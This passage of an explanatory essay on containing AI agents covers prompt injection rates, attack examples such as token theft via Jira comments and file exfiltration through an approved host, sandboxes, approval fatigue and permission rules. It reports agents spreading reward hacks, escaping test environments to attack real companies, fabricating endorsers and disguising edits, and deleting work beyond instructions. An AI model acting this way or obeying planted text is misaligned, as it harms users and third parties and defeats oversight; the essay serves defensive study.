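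Real actions aren't independent either. In the tool study, the risk rose after failed calls, so an agent's risk is higher than its average when the network is bad. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If a settings file always causes the model to fail, a company that uses the file in 1,000 runs of the same job may have 1,000 failures, while a company without it has none. This correlation can make the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula gives, but it also makes failures more likely to occur together.

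Agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. A company that measures p by testing one agent alone may therefore badly underestimate the risk of running hundreds that can read each other's work.

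## How easily outside text can steer an agent

Even if Dana's agent almost never misuses a permission by mistake, giving it broad permissions is risky because it reads text that strangers write. A stranger could get her database credential with a single bug report whose instructions the agent follows. AI companies train their models to resist such instructions and have made real progress, but before Dana relies on that training, she needs to know how well it works against people who are trying to defeat it.

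### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers have dealt with a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, since the 1990s. A careless website inserts whatever a visitor types into a query written in SQL, the language of most databases. If the visitor types SQL commands where the site expects a name, the database may run them, and the visitor can sometimes read or change everything it holds. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the visitor's text:

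```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database works out what the query does without looking at the visitor's text, then treats that text only as a name to look up.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that it is dangerous to assume the two are much the same, as many people with web security experience do. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can keep them apart, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In one of the post's examples, a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as the same kind of token.

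Developers can make such attacks harder by marking outside text as data, training a model to give its instructions priority over anything in that data, or trying to detect injections before the model acts on them. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" works poorly because an attacker can reword the request endlessly. David C thinks the better methods are worth using but doubts that they will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

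Even a perfect way of marking data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because agents have to follow some of the instructions they find, just as browsers have to run code from other sites. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that browsers have several protections against such code. A site can list the outside sources from which its pages may load scripts, and can have the browser check that a script hasn't changed since the developer approved it. The browser also limits which data a script from elsewhere can read.

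These protections work because the browser knows the address each script came from and the site's owner has decided which scripts to include. Text in an agent's prompt usually carries no reliable record of who wrote it, and the user often wants the agent to work out what needs doing, so nobody can approve the instructions beforehand. Android discourages apps from loading code dynamically, but an agent under a similar restriction couldn't learn a new tool from its documentation.

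Giving an agent permission to read exposes it to instructions as well as information. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to open and a source of hostile text. They describe prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which hostile text gets the agent to act with the user's authority. A browser agent is especially exposed because, as Anthropic notes, any page it visits could contain an attack.

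### Success rates in 2026

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents with planted text. It built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios from the entries, choosing attacks that worked on many models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making a payment. Anthropic gives results for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, in its September 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen.

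Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, with attacks succeeding 9.2% of the time after fifteen attempts. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. The conditions weren't identical. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general safety filters but without its protections against prompt injection, while Gray Swan reached the other models through public services that may have had extra safeguards.

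These results are a large improvement on 2025, when Progent reported attack success rates of 39.9% against GPT-4o and 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence. Its benchmark used different attacks, so the comparison is rough.

A fixed set of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, because developers learn to defend against the attacks they know about. Anthropic therefore also tests its models with Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, Anthropic uses attacks that professional testers developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per scenario.

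Anthropic ran each test with and without extra safeguards. In the coding and desktop tests these were probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browsing test added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, a combination Anthropic calls auto mode. The results for Fable 5.1 were:

| Test | Successful attempts, without safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
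|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a desktop | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Both coding tests used the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and this alone raised the success rate from 9% to 57%. Against Claude Opus 5, the rate rose from 2.7% to 90.9%. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, its employee Boris Cherny called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which was a fair description of how it performed against the attackers of the time.

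Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt. That is a reasonable objection to treating 57% as a forecast, but popular coding agents come with similar tools and settings for everyone, so an attacker can learn a lot by practising on their own copy.

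All of the stronger attacker's successes in the Fable 5.1 test were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One of Anthropic's safety filters sends requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8, and it redirected about 64% of the requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and no attack on it succeeded. This is encouraging for the newest models, but users can't assume that the model they choose will be the one that reads a hostile bug report.

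The same problem arises when a strong model hands routine work to a cheaper one. Anthropic's budget model, Claude Haiku 5.5, can serve as a coding subagent for its larger models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen.

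Agents used to be much easier to steer during desktop work. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Against Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in two of 14 desktop scenarios (14%) after 200 attempts.

Newer models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7, although added safeguards closed the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A company that relied on one model's resistance when setting permissions would have to retest it after each upgrade.

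### Inputs chosen to succeed

An average failure rate is useful for predicting honest mistakes, because ordinary work doesn't set out to cause them. Let f(x) be the chance that an agent does harm after reading a text x, and P(x) the share of its ordinary reading that x makes up. The agent's average risk is then

Σ P(x) × f(x)

An attacker doesn't draw texts from the agent's ordinary reading. Someone who could search every possible text would choose the one that works best, with a success rate of

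max f(x)

Suppose one in every 10,000 wordings of a malicious request always works on a particular model and the rest never do. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure a success rate of 0.01%, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it and succeed every time. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions sent to a thousand inboxes. If the instructions work, they compromise every agent that summarises one of those inboxes, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the owners.

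New attacks can also raise the measured risk of a model that hasn't changed. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that attackers given fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Two months later, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8%. The figure for Claude Fable 5 rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Anthropic had also started including answers from fallback models, but found that this didn't make the models less robust on the benchmark.

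A targeted attack made a much larger difference. Anthropic hired a company to test Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode on 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) then described an attack built for this product, which succeeded in 60–80% of attempts on a small sample. The results are compatible because the first test covered a broad collection of attacks, while the second used a single attack that its designer had refined until it worked.

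Attackers can choose which situations to target as well as how to word their attacks. If every desktop attempt against Opus 4.6 had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 30 attempts. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, so some situations must have been nearly immune while others were compromised after a few attempts. A company that tests its agent on a few resistant tasks could easily miss the vulnerable ones.

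### A check that is right 99% of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues object to relying on a model's good judgment as a security boundary, because an attacker can keep trying until it fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base, the part of a system that everything else depends on, small and predictable. For example, a processor can mark an area of memory as data and will then never run its contents as code.

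They add that nobody can prove a model will always follow a policy, the way engineers sometimes can for ordinary software, and they suspect that provable defences built on a model may be impossible. Attackers can also use optimisation methods to search for text that looks harmless but causes a violation, so failures are easier to find than a low average rate suggests. Operating systems have flaws too, but engineers can usually correct the code once they find one, whereas training a model to resist one wording may leave many others that work.

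Probabilistic defences can greatly reduce expected harm, even if they guarantee nothing. Anthropic's probes check what goes into the model and its classifier checks the actions that come out, so an attack has to get past both. If each independently missed one attack in ten, one in a hundred would get through.

The coding tests suggest that a model and its safeguards often fail on the same attacks. Against the stronger version of Shade, probes cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%. On Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted more attacks without probes, the rate fell only from 19% to 16%. The attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 were apparently hard for the probes to spot too. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers can therefore make a combined defence look much better than it is.

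Probes reduced the number of successful attempts more than the number of scenarios an attacker could eventually break. With Opus 5, the stronger attacker broke all 40 coding scenarios with or without probes. The main benefit was that the attacker needed more attempts, which gives a company more chances to notice the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Logging helps much less if the attacker has already refined the attack elsewhere.

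The value of reducing an attack's success rate depends on what a successful attack can do. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to £20 and receives 1,000 hostile messages a year. Reducing the success rate from 10% to 1% lowers the maximum expected loss from £2,000 to £200, which may be all the protection the shop needs. If the agent can also publish the customer database, a 1% success rate still means about ten successful attacks a year, and the first may do most of the damage. David C suggests a language model may be the wrong tool if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

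Resisting hostile text can also stop an agent from doing its work. The security company Reco tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with hostile prompts and gave them nearly identical safety scores. Opus 4.8 usually explained why it was refusing, while Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time. An empty response keeps the data safe, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent's work could plant text that triggers one.

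### From steering to damage

In a demonstration on Claude Code, a released product, the researcher wunderwuzzi got the agent to run an attacker's code on the user's computer when the user had asked only for a summary of a website. The agent needed permission to read the site, but the serious harm came from its permission to run programs, which the task didn't require. Without that permission, the text planted on the site might have produced a misleading summary instead. wunderwuzzi concludes that auto mode is no substitute for running the agent in an isolated environment.

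Excess permissions are a common factor in such attacks. Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven attacks on commercial AI products and find that several involved violations of least privilege, including attacks on Microsoft Copilot, Claude Code and the coding agents Devin and Cursor. But least privilege wouldn't have stopped all eleven, because in some cases the agent needed the data for its job. The fault in those cases was that nothing controlled where the data could go.

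A permission to search records can be too broad in the same way. Suppose a note planted in a company's customer records tells a sales agent to look up another customer's deals. If the agent's search tool covers every customer, a model that obeys the note can retrieve them. If the tool only accepts searches for the current customer, the model is just as easy to fool, but the search fails. Ayende Rahien's online shop applies this kind of restriction by refusing requests for other customers' orders.

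David C recommends a more general rule, which came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading email from strangers would have only the permissions its owner would give a stranger. The rule doesn't require anyone to detect attacks, but software has to track whose text the agent has read.

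How much this rule limits Dana's agent depends on whether her project is open source. If it is, a stranger can already read the code, propose a change and comment on the issue. Her agent could therefore read the bug report and propose a fix for her to review and accept. It could no longer open the file with the database credential, whatever instructions the report contained. If the code is private, the agent would lose access to it as soon as it read the report. Dana could instead have one agent turn the report into a short description, check it herself, and give the checked version to a second agent that never sees the original.

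## Where containment fails and what it costs

Limiting what an agent can reach helps against both mistakes and planted instructions, as long as the limits hold and the agent can still do its work. Containment can fail in three ways. An agent can break through a working boundary. Whoever sets up the boundary can leave a gap without noticing. Or the boundary can work as intended and still allow a harmful action.

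Agents have occasionally broken out of sandboxes. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and reached live systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other kinds of failure may well be more common. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the standard isolation software held up in every product it describes, but the parts the company had built around that software had flaws. Claude Code, for example, used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so code in a downloaded project could run before the user had agreed to anything.

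### Test systems connected to the internet by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed its escape in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January. The four incidents involved seven runs, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

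The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.

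Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by its models, which seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran parts of Mythos 5's attack with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

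The models behaved badly, but Anthropic also believes that none of this would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as planned. Only a sentence in the prompt separated the models from real companies, and it may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat those companies as part of a game. Gaps like this are hard to notice. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the end of July, and neither had detected the intrusion.

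### Internet access allowed on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It was testing seven models on simulated networks and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

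In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to vouch for the code, and when someone objected, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

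The agents ran in virtual machines that were isolated from AISI's other systems but had open internet access, so they had no need to break out, and none tried. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI hadn't restricted the network at all, but not by the result, since the filters were also off. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

Ten runs in 122 is a poor estimate of how often ordinary agents would do this. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that the people were real.

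Anthropic's agents had network access by mistake and AISI's had it by design, but both could reach far more than their task required. AISI's agents needed internet access to download tools, but it also let them create accounts, post comments and send files to strangers, because internet access includes everything that any website lets a visitor do. A short list of download sites with uploads blocked would have let the agents get their tools. It would also have made the test less realistic, since AISI wanted to see what a model could do with the same access as a human attacker. AISI now intends to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

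### Harm through an allowed service

A shorter list of approved sites wouldn't prevent every such failure, because a sandbox allows any request to an approved server, whether it's a repair or a disastrous deletion.

An outsider's report to Anthropic showed that an attacker could steal a user's files through Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, even though the sandbox, in Anthropic's words, "worked perfectly." Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved hosts, which have to include Anthropic's own servers. The report showed that a file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network check allowed the upload because it went to an approved host.

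The company now treats approving a host as granting access to every function the host offers. It fixed this hole by adding a check that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so the agent can contact the server only as that session's user.

Agents also misuse allowed services when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's internal log. One agent deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code server after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change the structure of a production database.

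*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and provides the best independent evidence on how often harm stays inside the boundary. Of the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% affected something outside the project the agent was working on. A sandbox limited to the project could have prevented many of those. In the other 58%, the agent damaged or leaked files inside the project, which it usually needs permission to read and change.

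Earlier steps can also make an otherwise harmless action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A supplier has planted a note that leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

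Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps this history, much as FIDES's labels follow data. When an agent writes a file after reading several others, the monitor assumes that the new file may contain something from each of them:

sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ … ∪ sources(input k)

The full invoices therefore remain among the sources of `report.csv`, whatever the agent says about the file. A file that contained only totals would also have the invoices as a source, so the monitor must also record how the agent made the file. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks that led to a harmful act fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

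Some damage from permitted actions is tolerable if the user can undo it. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command did. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes waited for the user's decision. YoloFS can restore overwritten and deleted files, but it can't undo the leak of a password.

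### Blocked work and extra set-up

A sandbox that is too restrictive for the job can lead users to switch it off. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work, some because they blocked tests, builds or access to a graphics processor. When a command fails in the sandbox, many agent programs offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether. People file these reports when they have a problem, so the reports don't measure how often a sandbox gets in the way.

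Engineers at Cursor had the same difficulty when they built a sandbox. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland write in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that even basic build and test steps often need unexpected permissions. Their agents also kept retrying blocked commands, so the engineers rewrote the error messages to name the restriction and, in some cases, suggest asking for more permission. The work took about three months on three operating systems, and they don't report how many tasks the finished sandbox still prevents.

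Stronger isolation caused other problems for Anthropic. At first, all of Cowork ran inside its virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. The company moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Its business customers then found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can collect logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

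The added computing time seems manageable. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on containing agents, describes a system that isolates an agent's third-party apps from one another and adds less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested. Another system saves and restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds. The larger burden is probably on the people who have to adjust the settings whenever an agent needs something new.

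Refusing agents altogether also has a drawback. Clinton (2026) argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that when a company bans agents, employees connect them to its systems anyway, and its security team can't see those agents. Clinton is a security chief at Anthropic, which sells agents, but his point applies to any restriction that is easier to get around than to work under.

### Prompts that people accept by habit

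Asking a person to approve each risky action should catch harm that a sandbox would permit. It works less well than it should because people read requests less carefully as they see more of them, a tendency called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in spring 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

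A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without warning, replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with automated review, but 13.6% is very low even allowing for that.

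Academic and independent studies also found many wrong approvals, though fewer than Anthropic did. Hossain and colleagues asked volunteers to judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands. The agent sometimes did things nobody had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

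| Study | People deciding | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a whole session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 40% |

The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, and some of Yan's unrequested actions were fairly harmless. But people did worst when bad requests were rarest, which is the situation most like ordinary work.

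Developers describe their own habits more favorably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the last figure is probably too low.

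Better prompts help, but they take longer to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55.0% of the bad requests when they saw only a short description of the action. They approved 24.2% when the prompt also showed the user's original rule, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action. With a plain log of the same facts, they approved 32.5%, but the study was too small to establish that the combined prompt is better than the log. The typical decision time roughly doubled, from 16 to 33 seconds. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, so a user can take this much care over only a few decisions a day.

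### More freedom inside a tighter boundary

Anthropic and Cursor both argue that a sandbox can make an agent both safer and more independent, because an agent that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need to ask before each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. These are the companies' own figures, and they show that agents worked with less supervision, but they don't show whether the agents did less damage.

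People may read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them, but this effect is probably small. An 84% cut would turn 100 prompts into 16 and keep a user in the early part of a session, where Anthropic's testers still missed 83% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's study, some participants wrote standing rules that allowed, forbade or required a prompt for each kind of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. When a prompt appeared for something nobody had requested, these participants approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who had to decide on every action. They also stopped fewer unrequested actions overall, even though their rules blocked some automatically. They chose to be prompted in 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves.

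The gain in safety therefore has to come from the boundary itself, and the argument for that is stronger. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt listed routine-looking steps, including an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so neither the model nor an approval prompt was likely to stop it. A sandbox without the credentials, or without a route to that address, would have stopped it every time.

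The argument fails if the boundary is looser than its owner thinks. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and several interviewees said they paid less attention there. That is reasonable if the sandbox excludes everything valuable, but if it has an open network or contains a forgotten password, the user's attention is a safeguard that is still needed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise argues that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Many users don't start with a firm boundary. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, three used a sandbox only if the user turned it on, two could fall back to running a blocked command outside it, and one had none.

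When people supervise an agent less closely, harmful actions that its permissions allow also go unchecked. Anthropic addresses this with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. In an earlier test on real work, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode is much better than a tired human reviewer, but not good enough to protect a production database on its own.

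If Dana's agent fixes the bug in a copy of the project, with no database credential and no network connection, it can run hundreds of commands without asking her, and the worst it can do is ruin the copy. But the finished change still has to leave the sandbox, and the sandbox can't verify that it is correct. Dana therefore has one decision to make carefully instead of hundreds, and there is some evidence that people take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for individual permissions but 39% of the plans it asks them to approve.

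## Choosing a level of containment

How tightly to contain an agent depends on how likely it is to make a harmful mistake, how much text from strangers it reads, and how large its blast radius is, meaning everything its permissions would let it damage or disclose. These factors can offset each other, so a company can tolerate an unreliable agent if it can ruin only a copy of a project. But even a very reliable agent may be too risky to trust with the only copy of a customer database.

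The blast radius is the easiest of these to work out. Dana can list the files and credentials her agent can reach, but its error rate changes with the model and the task, and its resistance to hostile text depends on the attacker. Two popular rules from 2025 therefore leave out probabilities and cover only what an agent can read and do.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

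- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An attacker needs three things to steal data through an agent: planted text that gives the instruction, the agent's access to the data, and an outside channel to send it through. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that an email tool can provide all three. Anyone can write to the inbox, and a message could tell the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them.

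Agents can leak data through channels that are easy to overlook. A web address can contain stolen data, so an agent can leak a password just by loading an image. *Agentic AI and Security* describes an attack on a company that copies support requests from the public into Jira, a work-tracking system that its agents read. In a support request, the attacker asks the agent to find any long strings starting with "eyj", as a common type of access token does, and record them in a comment. The public can read the comment, so the attacker can collect the tokens there.

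The rule forbids an agent from having access to private data, reading text from strangers and being able to send data out all at once, but allows any two of these. When a product has allowed all three, the software company has usually fixed it by blocking the ways to send data out. Willison warns that companies can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources on their own. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security.

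On Dana's laptop, an unrestricted agent has all three parts of the trifecta, because it reads a public bug report, can open the file with the database credential and can post public comments. Moving the agent into a container doesn't help if the container also holds the credential and has open internet access.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. It doesn't cover an attacker who destroys records without sending any data out, or an agent that deletes a database by mistake. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a smaller accident at an Australian gym. An AI assistant booked classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it.

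### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and extends it to some of these harms. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally

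Changing state means changing anything outside the model, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. Unlike the trifecta, the rule therefore covers an attacker who wants the agent to delete or buy something.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. With A and B, the assistant can read mail from anyone and search the whole inbox, but it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. With A and C, it can read strangers' mail and send replies, but only in a test environment without real data. With B and C, it can access the real inbox and send messages freely, but it reads messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must have human approval or another reliable check.

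An agent can also change properties during a session. In Meta's example, it starts by browsing the web without access to anything private, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens any internal systems. An instruction from a website may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send data to an attacker. By the same reasoning, it should also lose the ability to change those systems, because the instruction could lead it to delete their records.

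Meta's diagram of the rule labels each pair of properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). That overstates their safety. An agent with A and C but no private data can still spam strangers or attack somebody else's website. An agent with B and C can destroy a production database by mistake. Meta's hypothetical example of B and C is a coding agent that changes production systems with as little human intervention as possible, protected by a filter on who wrote the material it reads. Such a filter wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent, which did its damage without any hostile text.

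Meta's text qualifies the rule more than the diagram does. It excludes agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges from the rule's scope, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule also has practical weaknesses. Evoke Security (2025) objects that an agent with A and B may need a person to confirm its actions, which "shifts the burden to the user". The studies of approval prompts support this objection. Trustworthy inputs are also hard to identify, since a close friend can forward a stranger's email.

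Both rules help find dangerous combinations of permissions, but they don't distinguish an agent that could lose a day's work from one that could bankrupt a company. They also don't account for the usefulness lost when a permission is removed.

### An invented example of the costs

A simple way to include these costs is to estimate what each design would cost in an average year:

expected yearly cost = harmful events per year × reachable loss + friction

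The reachable loss is what one event could cost given the agent's permissions. Friction is the yearly cost of setting up and maintaining the controls, including the work they block. The figures below for Dana's company are invented.

| Design | Reachable loss | Friction | Total at 1 event a year | Total at 0.1 events | Total at 0.01 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's account | £500,000 | £0 | £500,000 | £50,000 | £5,000 |
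| Separate account | £50,000 | £5,000 | £55,000 | £10,000 | £5,500 |
| Sandbox | £2,000 | £20,000 | £22,000 | £20,200 | £20,020 |

At one event a year, the sandbox is much the cheapest. At one event a century, the ranking reverses and the developer's account is cheapest. If r is the number of events per year, the developer's account and the separate account cost the same when

500,000r = 50,000r + 5,000

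which gives r ≈ 0.011, or about one event in 90 years. The separate account and the sandbox cost the same at r ≈ 0.31, or about one event in three years. The separate account is the cheapest between those rates.

People who disagree about containment may therefore just have different event rates in mind.

An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day on 200 days a year, though, can stay at 0.01 events a year only if no more than one action in 20 million causes the full loss. The formula exaggerates the danger somewhat, because most harmful actions don't cause the loss of everything the agent can reach.

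The calculation also assumes that harmful events are equally frequent under every design, but people may supervise a sandboxed agent less. If that raised the number of harmful events in the sandbox from one a year to ten, the sandbox would cost £40,000 a year, which is still less than a separate account with one event a year.

The result depends heavily on friction. If a ready-made sandbox reduced friction to £5,000, it would always be better than the separate account, and it would be better than the developer's account at any rate above about 0.01. Making a sandbox easier to use can do more for safety than making it stricter, because more companies will find it worth using.

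### How an attacker changes the calculation

Ordinary mistakes are only one source of harmful events. Hostile text adds another:

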